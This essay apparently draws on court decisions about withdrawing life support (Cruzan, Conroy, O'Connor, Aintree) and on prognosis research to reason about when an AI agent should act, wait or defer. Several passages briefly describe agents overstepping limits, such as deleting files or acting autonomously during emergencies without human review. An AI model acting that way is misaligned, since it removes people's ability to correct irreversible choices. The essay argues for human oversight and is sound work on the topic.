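In these terms, Rehnquist thought D was small compared with H because somebody might correct a wrongful continuation, while Brennan thought D was large. D depends partly on how long the mistake lasts. Suppose wrongful withdrawal does 9 units of harm and each year of wrongful continuation does 1. If somebody will correct the mistake within a year, the threshold is 9/10. If nobody will correct it for nine years, as happened to JP, the threshold is 9/18, or 0.5. A default that is reasonable for a year can therefore be poor if nobody reviews the decision.

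In a 1988 Colorado poll that Brennan cited, 85 percent of respondents said they would not want tube feeding if they became permanently unconscious. If that were all anyone knew about a patient, p would be roughly 0.85, which is enough when the two mistakes are equally bad but too low when H is nine times D, since p must then exceed 0.9. If she had also once made a casual remark like Cruzan's, and people who would refuse feeding were twice as likely to make such a remark as people who would accept it, the odds would rise from 85:15 to 170:15. That would raise p to about 0.92, so a single casual remark would be enough to change the decision.

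Many judges would resist this calculation because a poll only shows what other people want. Courts also define clear and convincing evidence in words, such as "a firm belief or conviction", so 0.9 is only an illustration. But the example shows that a decision can be close to the threshold even when the formula favours acting.

### The option of waiting

The formula so far assumes that someone must act now or never. Often they can wait and find out more.

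Suppose p = 0.92 and H = 9D. Acting now has an expected loss of 0.08 × 9D, or 0.72D, while permanently holding back has an expected loss of 0.92D, so acting is better. But if a conclusive test is available, waiting for the result ensures the right choice, and the only losses come from the test and the delay. If those losses total less than 0.72D, waiting is better than acting, even though p is above the threshold.

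A test that does little harm is worth using over a wide range of p. If the combined harm from the test and the delay is 0.2D, testing is the best choice when p is between 0.2 and about 0.98. Below that range it is better to hold back, and above it to act without testing. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes a similar pair of thresholds that Pauker and Kassirer worked out for tests that are sometimes wrong. An unreliable test is worth less. If it gives the right answer nine times in ten, whichever answer is correct, then at p = 0.92 it is worth waiting for only if the combined harm is less than about 0.56D. A test that could not change the decision is worth nothing, as *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out about medical tests.

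Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that it can justify postponing an irreversible project, such as building on wild land, even when the project's expected benefits exceed its costs. Waiting a year lets a decision-maker learn more before choosing whether to build on land that can't be restored afterward. This holds even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk.

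Rehnquist's list of things that might happen later is an argument for keeping options open. It works only if useful information is likely to arrive and the delay would not do more harm than the information would do good. In Cruzan's case, new testimony did arrive. But there was little medical reason to wait, since the latest recovery on record from such a state had come after 22 months and she had been in it for seven years. In JP's case, his doctors learned nothing from further waiting that would have justified feeding him.

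### When an AI agent should do nothing

For many irreversible actions, doing nothing is a good default. Suppose an AI agent is considering whether to delete a company's old backups. Keeping them costs $50 a month, and deleting them would cost the company $500,000 if it turned out to need them. To justify deleting them now rather than in a month, the probability that the company won't need them that month must exceed 500,000/500,050, or about 0.9999. Hardly any agent's estimate is reliable enough for that, and waiting a month costs only $50 and gives an engineer time to check. The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights or making a large payment that is not yet due.

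The probability in the formula has to reflect how often such judgements prove correct, which may differ from the confidence an agent reports. Suppose an agent reports 95 percent confidence but is right only 80 percent of the time. If H = 9D, the threshold is 0.9, so the agent would act, with an expected loss of 1.8D, compared with 0.8D for holding back. A company should therefore check an agent's past estimates against outcomes before relying on new ones.

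Doing nothing is a bad default when the harm from delay is irreversible. Black noted that most patients enter critical care as emergencies, often too ill to express their wishes. If doctors waited for consent or proof of what each patient wanted, many would die. English doctors can rely on the best-interests rule instead, so in an emergency they usually treat first.

A cyberattack can call for the same approach. Suppose an alarm indicates that malicious software is encrypting a hospital's files, and an agent can disconnect the affected computers. If the agent disconnects them and the alarm is false, staff lose an hour's work. If the alarm is real and the agent waits for an engineer to wake up, the hospital may lose its records. If losing the records would be nine times as bad as losing the hour's work, the agent should disconnect the computers once the probability of an attack passes 0.1.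 The threshold might be different for a computer that controls patients' infusion pumps. The hospital should set it for each group of machines before an attack, when people have time to think.

Electricity grids leave even less time. When a large power station fails, the grid company may have to cut off some customers within seconds to stop the failure from spreading. Companies already use automatic relays for this, because nobody could approve each disconnection in time. But a needless disconnection can kill someone who depends on a ventilator at home. People can still decide in advance which districts to disconnect first and which to protect, and an engineer can read that fixed plan and reject it. If the company instead let an AI agent choose the districts during the emergency, with nobody able to intervene, the agent would be deciding alone.

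Concurring in *Cruzan*, Justice Antonin Scalia illustrated why inaction deserves no special status. It would make little sense, he wrote, to forbid people to drown themselves by walking into the sea but let them sit on the beach until the tide covers them. A better default for an AI agent than inaction is whichever available option leaves people most able to change course later. That means keeping the backups and usually disconnecting the infected computers.

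### When stopping is too hard

Starting a ventilator in an emergency keeps the choice open only if doctors may later turn it off. Brennan quoted a warning from a presidential commission on medical ethics that staff who fear they will find it very difficult to stop a treatment may not start it, even though it might have saved the patient. He also cited New Jersey judges who feared that families would be pushed into premature decisions to let a patient die. A rule meant to protect life could then cause deaths that would not appear in the records of withdrawal decisions. The commission's warning is a prediction about behavior rather than a measured effect. Black wrote only that a requirement to go to court before stopping tube feeding might conceivably make some doctors reluctant to start it.

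The hospital's IT department could face the same problem. If three managers had to approve reconnecting each computer the agent took offline, staff would soon be tempted to switch the agent off, and the next attack would spread unchecked. It would be better to let one engineer on duty reconnect a computer after checking that it is clean. The agent should alert that engineer as soon as it disconnects a computer. By a fixed time, the engineer should have to either reconnect it or record a reason for keeping it offline. If the engineer does neither, the alert should go to a second person, because a ward may need a computer that has been left offline by default.

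## Choosing who speaks for those affected, and by what standard

Whatever the default, someone must gather evidence of the patient's wishes and know what it has to prove. Missouri's judges let Nancy Cruzan's parents rely only on her own earlier statements, but other courts have let families use broader evidence, including the patient's values, past medical choices and present suffering.

### The order of standards

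*Best Interests and Decisions to Withdraw Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Johnson and Cerminara, 2025) describes the order that American courts usually follow. If the patient left instructions that fit her situation, the surrogate follows them. If she did not, the surrogate uses substituted judgment, which means working out what she would have chosen from her values, beliefs and earlier statements. If nobody knows enough about her for that, the surrogate uses the best interests standard, weighing the benefits of treatment against its burdens.

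The legal basis for following a patient's instructions, or for using substituted judgment, is her right to control her own body. The best-interests standard rests instead on the state's power to protect people who cannot protect themselves, so a surrogate who applies it because the patient's wishes are unknown cannot claim to be exercising her right.

An instruction can be hard to distinguish from evidence for substituted judgment. A woman who said she never wanted to be "hooked up to machines" has not clearly refused a feeding tube, but she has revealed something about her values. Much of the litigation since *Quinlan* has been about how much such a remark should count.

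### Claire Conroy and the three tests

Claire Conroy was 84 and lived in a New Jersey nursing home. She had severe dementia, could not speak and lay curled in bed with a gangrenous leg. But she was awake, her eyes sometimes followed people around the room, and she sometimes smiled when somebody combed her hair. Her nephew, who was also her guardian, wanted doctors to remove the feeding tube in her nose. Her own doctor refused, while a specialist who testified for the nephew said he would have removed it. Conroy died before the courts had finished with the case, but the New Jersey Supreme Court decided it anyway, in *Matter of Conroy* (1985), because many other families faced the same choice.

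They limited their ruling to nursing-home residents like her, who had once been competent, were now severely and permanently impaired, and would probably die within about a year. A guardian could stop treatment if the case met any of three tests.

- Under the subjective test, it must be clear that this particular patient would have refused the treatment in these circumstances. A living will can show this, and so can remarks to friends, religious beliefs or a consistent pattern of medical choices.
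- Under the limited-objective test, some trustworthy evidence that she would have refused is enough, but the burdens of her life with the treatment must also markedly outweigh its pleasures.
- Under the pure-objective test, the guardian needs no evidence of her wishes. The burdens must again markedly outweigh the pleasures, and her pain must be so severe and unavoidable that continuing treatment would be inhumane. Even then, treatment continues if she once said that she wanted to live despite any pain.

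So the less a guardian knows about what the patient wanted, the more suffering he has to prove. The judges measured the burden as a difference:

Net burden = suffering if treatment continues − suffering if treatment stops

Removing Conroy's feeding tube would have meant about a week of possibly painful dehydration, while keeping it would have meant up to a year of whatever pain she felt with it. Nobody had established how much pain that was. The specialist called it "an open question" whether she felt any at all, and the trial judge had turned down a neurologist's testimony as unnecessary. The evidence of her wishes was also thin. She had avoided doctors all her life and had tried to refuse going into hospital, which was enough evidence of her wishes for the limited-objective test but not for the subjective one. Without better evidence about her pain, her case failed all three tests. The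 judges listed what her nephew should have looked into, such as her religious beliefs, her reaction to her sisters' deaths and other ways of feeding her.

In *Matter of Conroy* the judges also admitted that they had been wrong in *Quinlan* to disregard what Karen Ann Quinlan told her friends. They refused to let anyone end treatment because a patient's life seemed to have little quality or little value to society. They thought that power would put isolated and disabled people at intolerable risk. Because of this caution, the decision depends mostly on pain when the patient's wishes are unclear. Justice Alan Handler objected to this in a partial dissent, since some people dread dependence or indignity more than pain.

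### Mary O'Connor and the limits of remembered remarks

Three years later the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, took a much stricter line in *In re Westchester County Medical Center* (1988), usually known as *O'Connor*. Mary O'Connor, aged 77, had worked in a hospital for twenty years and cared for her husband and two of her brothers as they died of cancer. After a series of strokes she was awake and could answer simple questions, but she could no longer swallow. The hospital wanted to feed her through a tube. Her two daughters, both practical nurses, objected. Their mother had said for years that she never wanted to lose her dignity or burden anyone, and that it was "monstrous" to keep people alive with machinery when they were not going to get better. After heart failure in 1984, she told one daughter she would never want any sort of life support.

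Two lower courts sided with the daughters, but the Court of Appeals reversed by five votes to two. Chief Judge Sol Wachtler wrote that the daughters had to show, by clear and convincing evidence, a "firm and settled commitment" to refusing treatment in circumstances like these. He thought O'Connor's remarks were like those many people make after watching an agonising death. He warned that if judges routinely treated such remarks as refusals, few nursing-home patients would ever receive life-sustaining treatment. O'Connor had mostly been talking about people with terminal cancer, which she did not have, and her daughters admitted that they did not know what she would choose now. Wachtler also rejected substituted judgment altogether, because he thought nobody should decide for another person what quality of life is acceptable.

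Judge Richard Simons replied in dissent that this rule required "humans to exercise foresight they do not possess". Putting her wishes in writing would not have helped O'Connor, because nobody doubted that she had made the remarks, and the majority objected that they were not specific enough. Judge Stewart Hancock agreed that the hospital should win but called the rule unworkable, since no evidence can prove what a person who has lost capacity wants today. He and Simons worried about patients who had never been able to express a view. In 1981 the same court had refused to let a mother stop blood transfusions for her son Charles Storar, who was dying of bladder cancer at 52 and had a mental age of 18 months. The transfusions caused him continuous pain, according to Simons, and the blood in his urine frightened him.

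Wachtler was right to take the daughters' admission seriously, but under his rule the judges still decided for O'Connor. When her remarks fell short of the rule's standard, the judges put their preference for preserving life above the best guess of the people who knew her. New York's legislature abandoned the rule in 2010, when it allowed surrogates to follow a patient's wishes or, if they could not reasonably find out what those were, to act in the patient's best interests.

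### Best interests in England

England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 also puts the patient's own instructions first. An adult can refuse life-sustaining treatment in advance if she does so in writing, with a signature and a witness, and if her refusal covers the treatment and circumstances that later arise. Without a valid refusal, whoever makes the decision must act in her best interests. The Act lists what that person has to consider:

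- whether the patient is likely to regain capacity, and when
- how to help her take part in the decision
- her past and present wishes and feelings, especially any she wrote down
- the beliefs and values that would have influenced her
- anything else she would probably have taken into account
- the views of people who care for her, where it is practicable to consult them

If the treatment is life-sustaining, the decision-maker must not be motivated by a desire to bring about the patient's death. The Act does not assign weights to the factors it lists, so two careful people can consider them all and disagree.

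In *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013), the UK Supreme Court explained how to use the list. David James, aged 68, had spent about seven months in intensive care when his hospital asked a judge to declare that doctors could lawfully withhold resuscitation and other invasive treatments if he got worse. The judge refused. The Court of Appeal made the declaration, with new evidence that his condition had deteriorated. James had died by the time the Supreme Court ruled.

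The justices wrote that decision-makers must look at the patient's "welfare in the widest sense", social and psychological as well as medical. They should try to put themselves in his place and ask what his attitude would be. The barristers of 39 Essex Chambers point out that this meant rejecting a test of what a reasonable patient would want. A treatment could be worthwhile without restoring James to health, provided it gave him back a life he would value. The trial judge had therefore been right on the evidence he heard. By the time of the appeal, however, James had little prospect of regaining even his earlier quality of life, according to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, so the Court of Appeal had also reached the right result.

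The English best-interests test thus takes in most of the evidence an American surrogate would use for substituted judgment. But in England the patient's probable choice counts heavily without being decisive.

### One patient, several answers

Ruth Adler, an invented patient, is 81. A stroke has left her conscious but unable to speak or swallow, and with a feeding tube she might live for a year. She winces when nurses turn her and smiles when her grandson visits. In her living will, she refused tube feeding if she became permanently unconscious. After visiting her brother in a nursing home, she told her daughter several times that she would rather die than live like that. Two years ago, she declined heart surgery because she did not want to spend her last years as a patient.

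Now change the facts. Suppose Ruth never said or wrote anything about treatment and is in severe pain that no drug relieves.

| Standard | Ruth as first described | Ruth silent and in severe pain |
|---|---|---|
| Her written instructions | Do not apply, because she is conscious | None exist |
| New York's rule of 1988 | Continue feeding | Continue feeding |
| Substituted judgment that accepts inexact remarks | Stop feeding | No answer |
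| New Jersey's tests of 1985 | Continue, unless a guardian finds her wishes clear enough for the subjective test | Stop, under the pure-objective test |
| English best interests | Could go either way | Probably stop |

No standard on the list is always the most protective. The New York rule protects Ruth from a daughter who misremembers, but it leaves her in agony if she never said what she wanted. The best-interests standard can relieve that agony, but in the first version it lets a judge put his reading of her smile above what she told her family.

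### Patients who are conscious

Conroy, O'Connor and Ruth are all awake, which seems to matter more to judges than the standard they say they are applying. Johnson and Cerminara studied cases about patients in a minimally conscious state, who show slight and inconsistent signs of awareness. They found that US courts have generally refused to let surrogates withdraw feeding from these patients, although they often allow it for patients in a vegetative state.

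Michael Martin had told his wife many times that he did not want to live in a coma or a vegetative state, or be dependent like the nursing-home residents he had seen in films. The Michigan Supreme Court found this insufficient because he had not clearly refused treatment in the state he was actually in. Days before his accident, Robert Wendland talked about his father-in-law's slow death and told his wife, "Don't let that happen to me." Afterward, he repeatedly pulled out his feeding tube. A California judge had a "strong suspicion" that Wendland would have wanted to die, but required more explicit evidence.

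According to Johnson and Cerminara, the judges in these cases named substituted judgment as the standard but required evidence as precise as a written instruction. Hardly anyone describes a future disability that exactly, so families lose, and judges decide by the patient's best interests instead. They then often give great weight to preserving life. They suppose that a conscious patient may have an unexpressed wish to live, but take less seriously the possibility that she has one to die. An English judge reasoned similarly in *W v M* (2011), about a woman who had often said that she would not want to live in complete dependence.

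The pattern is real, but it comes from few cases, all of which reached court because people disagreed. The mothers of Martin and Wendland each opposed their son's wife. Where the family and the doctors agree, they may stop treatment without going to court, so we can learn little about ordinary practice from these rulings. Johnson and Cerminara are persuasive on the narrower point that a standard meant for people who left no exact instructions should not require them. They would reserve the best-interests standard for patients whose views nobody knows or can infer.

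### Who counts as a surrogate

A patient can usually appoint a surrogate in advance. If she hasn't, most American states rank the candidates by law. New York's list begins with a court-appointed guardian, followed by the spouse or domestic partner, adult children, parents, adult siblings and close friends. The order is a rough guide to who probably knows the patient best. It can be badly wrong, as when a husband who has not spoken to his wife for years outranks the friend she sees every day.

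States also bar some people from deciding for a patient. New York excludes a legally separated spouse and, generally, any of the hospital's employees who are not related to the patient. The New Jersey judges in *Conroy* wanted a court to examine even an existing guardian's knowledge of the patient, his motives and any conflicts of interest. A nephew who will inherit may still be an honest guardian, but someone should know about the inheritance before he decides.

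Under English law, relatives have no power to decide for a patient merely because they are relatives. Doctors consult them and then reach their own view of the patient's best interests. An attorney whom the patient appointed can refuse life-sustaining treatment for her, but only if the document appointing the attorney expressly allows it.

Many patients have nobody to speak for them. The *Conroy* judges cited a Senate report which found that more than half of American nursing-home residents had no living parents, siblings or children. In England, the NHS must usually bring in an independent mental capacity advocate when a patient needs a serious treatment decision and it can consult only paid staff. The advocate can question the doctors and gather evidence of what the patient would want, but cannot refuse treatment for her. Florida lets a hospital's ethics committee choose a clinical social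 worker whom the hospital does not employ as the patient's proxy. In New York, doctors may withdraw treatment from such a patient without a judge's approval only in narrow circumstances, chiefly when she will die imminently whatever they do.

A patient in New York with no one close to them may therefore stay on treatment that a daughter could have stopped. But loosening the rule would let strangers end treatment for such patients. Johnson and Cerminara consider them at risk of both too much treatment and too little.

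### How often surrogates are right

In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler pooled 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Researchers had asked each patient which treatments they would want in hypothetical illnesses, then asked the surrogate to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than the rest, and earlier conversations about treatment did not improve accuracy.

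These figures measure how often surrogates' answers match patients' own answers to a questionnaire. A healthy person imagining a stroke may misjudge what she would want after one, so a surrogate who contradicts her answer isn't necessarily wrong about her. The 68 percent is also an average over many kinds of decision, but Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, mistakenly writes that accuracy rarely exceeds it.

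Even so, surrogates get nearly one prediction in three wrong, which is a poor record for decisions about life and death. The work is also hard on them. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites research in which surrogates reported stress, guilt and doubt about whether they had decided correctly.

A stranger with a good survey might do better on some questions. Going by the Colorado poll that Brennan cited in *Cruzan*, a stranger who assumed that every permanently unconscious patient would refuse tube feeding would be right in 85 percent of cases. But the stranger would be wrong about every patient who wanted feeding, and would do no better than chance on a question that divides people evenly.

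### Software that predicts a patient's wishes

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined version of this, the Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, values and treatment choices. A statistical model would then use the choices of similar people to estimate how likely an incapacitated patient would be to want a given treatment. Rid and Wendler thought it would predict patients' preferences at least as accurately as surrogates do. They suggested it could inform a discussion, or act as either a "weak default" that applies unless the surrogate objects or a "strong default" that only compelling reasons could override.

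Brian Earp and colleagues have proposed a personalised version called the P4. Its developers would further train a large language model on one patient's emails, blog posts, social media and medical records. They could add her answers to hypothetical choices, and she could say how much weight each source should get. The result would be a "digital psychological twin" that doctors could consult once she could no longer answer for herself.

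Supporters hope that such software would make fewer mistakes than a frightened relative and spare families some of the burden. But Ahmad wrote in October 2025 that no hospital had put an AI surrogate into clinical use, and Funer and Hempeler describe only early studies of whether predictors are feasible. Predictors are hard to test because nobody can ask an unconscious patient whether the software was right. Checking them against a questionnaire the patient filled in while healthy has the same weakness as it does in studies of human surrogates.

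#### Fairness between groups

In American hospitals, Black patients are less likely than White patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, which instruct staff not to try to restart the heart. Ahmad attributes this partly to historical mistrust and partly to different preferences. A model trained on these records would learn the difference but not the reasons for it.

A common remedy in computer science is to make the model recommend the order equally often for each group. Suppose two groups have 1,000 patients each, and 600 in the first and 300 in the second want the order. If the model recommends it for 450 people in each group, at least 150 people in the first group miss a recommendation they wanted, and at least 150 in the second get one against their wishes.

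Equalising the error rates does not fully solve this. If the model wrongly recommends the order for 10 percent of those who do not want it, that is 40 people in the first group and 70 in the second. Ahmad would instead penalise wrongful recommendations more heavily in training, because an unwanted order can irreversibly deny a patient treatment, whereas doctors can reconsider the lack of one. Brennan's answer to Rehnquist applies here too, because a patient revived against her will has also suffered irreversible harm.

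#### Whether a prediction can carry authority

Another objection applies even to a very accurate predictor. Funer and Hempeler draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argued that writing an advance directive is itself a choice, as well as evidence of what someone would choose. If software correctly guesses that a woman would refuse treatment, it has only described her preference, and she has not exercised her right to refuse as she would have by signing a directive. Critics add that she might care about the reasons for the decision, or might want her husband to decide even if he is more likely to be wrong.

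Earp and colleagues accept that respecting a patient means more than satisfying her preferences. Like Funer and Hempeler, they rank her deliberate instructions above any prediction. Funer and Hempeler conclude that developers should do more to help people think through and record their wishes while they can. This seems right, although earlier programmes with that aim have had mixed results, and some people will always fall ill before writing anything down.

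For those people, a prediction is useful evidence, provided a surrogate can question and reject it. It would have authority only if the patient had knowingly given it some, for example by writing that doctors should follow the predictor if her sons disagreed. Without that permission, a "weak default" is an AI that acts unless a human stops it, and a patient with no family may have nobody to do so. One proposal would give an "autonomy algorithm" the decision when a patient has no legally authorised surrogate. But such patients often have unstable housing and scattered medical records, so the software would have the least information in the cases it decided without a surrogate.

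### What an AI agent may infer about its user

A similar order of standards applies to an AI agent. It can follow an explicit instruction, infer what its user would want, or judge what would be good for the user. The big difference is that the user can usually answer a question.

Suppose an agent manages files for Daniel, who runs a small theatre company, and he tells it to clear out whatever the company no longer needs. It finds the only recording of a 2009 production. Daniel has deleted forty similar recordings, and the agent estimates a 95 percent chance that he would delete this one. If Daniel were in a permanent coma and the agent were his surrogate, that inference might be the best guide available. But he is only on a flight until this evening, so the agent can wait and ask him.

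Before a guardian could decide for a patient like Conroy, a court had to find that she could not make this particular decision herself and would not regain the ability. Similarly, before an agent relies on inferred wishes to take an irreversible action, it should establish that its user cannot answer in time. Here the deletion can wait, so the agent should ask.

New York's strict rule, which was too harsh for Mary O'Connor, suits this situation rather well. A vague remark should not count as permission for something permanent when the agent can get a specific answer by sending one message. Daniel's forty earlier deletions are good evidence of his taste, but they are not an instruction. If he wants to avoid the questions, he can write a standing instruction to delete any recording more than ten years old, which the agent can act on because it is a deliberate choice.

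Even a standing instruction can become unsuitable when circumstances change. English law sets aside an advance refusal if there are reasonable grounds to think that circumstances have arisen that the patient did not anticipate and that would have changed her mind. Suppose the lead actor in the 2009 production died last week and his widow has asked for the recording. Daniel's rule covers the recording, but he didn't anticipate this situation when he wrote it, so the agent should check with him.

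Inferred wishes are a better basis for preserving something than for destroying it. If the storage company will erase the recording at six unless somebody pays $30, and Daniel lands at seven, the agent can reasonably pay. It may have wasted $30 of his money, but he can still decide whether to keep the recording.

A judgment about someone's interests is the weakest of the three grounds. An agent that deletes the recording because it concludes that Daniel would be happier with less clutter is relying on its own idea of a good life, without a daughter's knowledge of him. The *Conroy* judges allowed such reasoning only for patients who could no longer speak, and mainly to end severe suffering. Daniel can still speak, so the agent can message him its opinion and let him decide.

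### People the user does not represent

Suppose the same folder holds the only pay records of actors who worked for the company in the 1990s, and some of them need those records to claim pensions. Daniel reads the agent's warning and explicitly tells the agent to delete the records. His instruction establishes only what he wants. He owns the files, but he does not speak for the actors, and he might gain from the deletion because the company could owe some of them money. A judge who examined his knowledge and motives, as *Conroy* requires for a guardian, would not choose him to represent them.

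Medicine is of limited use here, because a patient's right over her own body gives nobody authority over a stranger's pension. The agent's operators can ask the people affected directly if they can identify and reach them. The company could write to the actors and offer each a copy before deleting anything.

When an action affects thousands of people, it is impossible to ask them all, and substituted judgment fails too because there is no single person whose choice could be reconstructed. For example, a water company's agent might plan to shut off a district's supply for four hours of repairs, with a survey suggesting that 95 percent of residents would accept this. The other 5 percent may include a woman on home dialysis, who needs the water to stay alive. The New Jersey justices relied on what most people would choose when they allowed the withdrawal of Quinlan's respirator, but they used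 the majority's view as evidence of what one patient wanted, whereas the agent would be using it to override someone who wants the opposite.

People in her position are like patients with no family, and a company could adapt the arrangements made for those patients by naming someone in advance to look for people a permanent action might harm and speak for them. Florida's rule that the hospital must not employ the proxy is worth copying, since an engineer who has promised to finish the repairs by Friday is a poor advocate for the woman on dialysis. England's advocates can only question and report. When an action could kill a stranger, the representative should also be able to withhold approval, in this case until someone has found the woman and arranged another supply.

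## Getting an independent second opinion on the facts

A daughter may know what her mother would want if she were never going to wake up, but she has to rely on a doctor to tell her whether her mother will wake up. If the doctor is wrong, the daughter can honestly apply the right standard and still make a choice her mother would have hated. A second opinion is meant to catch that mistake before treatment stops.

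### Who gives the second opinion

In England and Wales, the British Medical Association and the Royal College of Physicians set out the rules for stopping tube feeding in *Clinically-assisted nutrition and hydration and adults who lack the capacity to consent* (2018). Doctors should get a second opinion unless the patient will die within hours or days, has validly refused the treatment in advance or has appointed an attorney with power to decide.

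The reviewer must know the condition, have experience of best-interests decisions, be able to act independently and not belong to the team treating the patient. A senior nurse can qualify. The rules are stricter when a sudden brain injury has left a previously healthy patient in a vegetative or minimally conscious state, because she might live for many years with a feeding tube. The reviewer should then come from outside the organisation that cares for her and have had no earlier part in the case. If this is not practicable, staff must record why. If the treating doctor does not specialise in these disorders, the reviewer must be a specialist, because misdiagnosis is very common outside specialist units.

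The reviewer examines the patient rather than relying on the file alone, and does so by video only in exceptional cases. They check that colleagues ordered the right tests and interpreted them correctly, and they go through the evidence of the patient's wishes. They can also talk to staff, relatives and anyone who disagrees with the decision. The reviewer then writes a report giving their own judgment and any doubts. If the two clinicians disagree, they discuss the case and may seek a further opinion or mediation. Black explained in 2018 that an unresolved difference of medical opinion should go to court, so the first doctor cannot overrule the second.

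Florida's rule is much shorter. Florida Statutes' *Determination of patient condition* (2024) requires the patient's primary physician and at least one other physician to "separately examine the patient". Each must sign the findings in the medical record before anyone withdraws treatment. They decide only medical questions, such as whether the patient may recover capacity, while a British reviewer also judges whether stopping treatment is in the patient's best interests. Florida's rule does not bar the second physician from being a close colleague of the first.

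### How a prognosis can confirm itself

Doctors usually learn that a prognosis was too gloomy when the patient gets better. If they withdraw treatment and the patient dies, they lose that chance to find out. According to *Burying our mistakes*, as many as 70 percent of deaths after acute brain injury result from withholding or withdrawing treatment.

Suppose 100 patients have the same abnormal brain scan, and 20 of them would recover if treatment continued. Their doctors believe that hardly anyone recovers from such an injury, so they withdraw treatment from 90 patients without knowing which ones would recover. All 90 die, and two of the other ten recover. The hospital's records now show that 98 percent of patients with this scan did not recover, although the figure would have been 80 percent if everyone's treatment had continued. The next doctor to consult the records will be even more willing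 to withdraw treatment, and a second doctor who relies on the same records will probably agree.

This is called a self-fulfilling prophecy, and its effect is very hard to measure. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of 2,391 patients who were unresponsive after their hearts had stopped. At least 26 percent regained consciousness and left the hospital alive. Another 60 percent died either after doctors withdrew treatment, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest when doctors may have withheld some treatment. If all of these patients could have recovered, the true recovery rate could be as high as 86 percent. Nobody believes it is that high, but the records alone can't show how much lower it is.

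#### Patients whose treatment continued

Researchers can estimate what would have happened by finding similar patients whose treatment continued. *Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Sanders, 2024) did this with data from TRACK-TBI, an American study of traumatic brain injury. The data covered 1,392 intensive-care patients at 18 trauma centres (Mass General Brigham, *Study Reveals Patients with Brain Injuries Who Died After Withdrawal*, 2024). The researchers used a statistical model to estimate, from details such as age and injury, how likely each patient was to have treatment withdrawn. They then paired patients who died after withdrawal with patients who had a similar estimated likelihood but stayed on treatment.

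Of the 90 patients who died after withdrawal, half had treatment withdrawn within 5.4 days of the injury. The researchers found matches for 80 of them. At six months they could follow 56 of the matched patients, of whom 31 had died. More than 30 percent of the survivors had regained at least partial independence. (The figure in the hospital group's press release is more than 40 percent.) Among the matched patients with the highest likelihood of withdrawal, none had regained that much independence at six months, but two had by twelve months.

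So death was still the most common outcome, and the estimate of recovery rests on only 25 survivors. The researchers could also match patients only on what had been recorded. A doctor may have noticed something ominous that was not in the data, in which case the patients who died were worse off than their matches. The results are good evidence that some of the 90 would have recovered, but weak evidence of how many.

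A later study suggests that doctors often decide too early to know whether a patient will recover. *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (UPMC, 2026) reports on more than 500 patients with severe brain injuries at UPMC, a hospital group in Pittsburgh. More than a third of those who were fully dependent after three months had regained at least partial independence by two years. Shawn Eagle, the lead researcher, says that patients who recover well often do not follow commands until nearly two weeks after the injury, whereas withdrawal often happens within three days. Two doctors who separately examine such a patient on the third day may both find her unresponsive and wrongly conclude that she will not recover. Examining her again ten days later could be more useful than asking a third doctor now, provided she would have accepted treatment for that long.

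#### Awareness that a bedside examination misses

A different kind of test can also reveal what a repeated examination would miss. In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) studied 353 adults at six centres in several countries. They gave patients instructions such as "imagine playing tennis" while recording brain activity with a scanner (functional MRI) or electrodes on the scalp (EEG). Of the 241 patients who had shown no response to commands at the bedside, 60 (25 percent) responded on at least one of the brain tests.

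Trained examiners had assessed these patients at the bedside on a standard scale, without knowing the brain test results. A second careful examiner using the same scale would therefore probably have missed many of the 60 too.

The 25 percent figure may not apply to patients in general. The participants were a convenience sample, typically tested about eight months after injury, so many had already survived the period when most withdrawals of life support happen. The share with hidden responses ranged from 2 to 45 percent across centres, which used different tasks and methods. About half of the 60 had already shown some other sign of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. The brain tests also miss many patients who can respond. Of 112 patients who responded to commands at the bedside, only 38 percent responded on the brain tests, so a negative result is poor evidence that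 a patient is unaware. Nor does a positive result establish that a patient will recover or would want to go on living.

#### How often experts disagree

Elmer and colleagues also asked 38 international experts to review the 1,431 deaths in their study that might have been avoidable. Three or four experts saw each patient's history, brain scans and EEG, and each separately estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left the hospital alive if treatment had continued.

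Every expert put the chance below 1 percent in 36 percent of cases and at 1 percent or more in 16 percent. They were split in the remaining 48 percent. They agreed more often at a threshold of 5 percent, with all of them putting the chance below it in 69 percent of cases. But they typically felt "very confident" even when they disagreed.

When experts unknowingly reviewed 34 of the cases again at least a year later, they usually gave the same answer. So asking the same doctor to reconsider is unlikely to reveal much, but another doctor often gives a different answer. Experts from the hospital that had treated the patients were also more pessimistic than outsiders. This supports the British preference for an external reviewer, although the outsiders may just have been less sure about an unfamiliar hospital. Nobody can establish who was right because the patients had died, which the experts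 knew. The experts had also learned their profession from the same kind of incomplete records.

### What independence is worth

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 percent of errors, and an objection from either one stops the action. More errors will get past both if they tend to miss the same ones.

Let p be the probability that a reviewer misses an error, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the two reviewers' misses. It is 0 if they miss errors independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. For two events that each have probability p, the correlation is defined as

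ρ = (P(both miss) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Rearranging this gives

**P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)**

If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of errors and their misses are uncorrelated, both will miss 1 percent of errors. With a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 5.5 percent (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09), more than five times as many, even though the second reviewer is just as accurate.

A correlation of 0.5 has the same effect as a second reviewer who copies the first reviewer half the time. Out of 1,000 errors, the first reviewer misses 100. The second copies the first on 50 of these and misses them all. She judges the other 50 herself and misses five, so 55 errors get past both reviewers.

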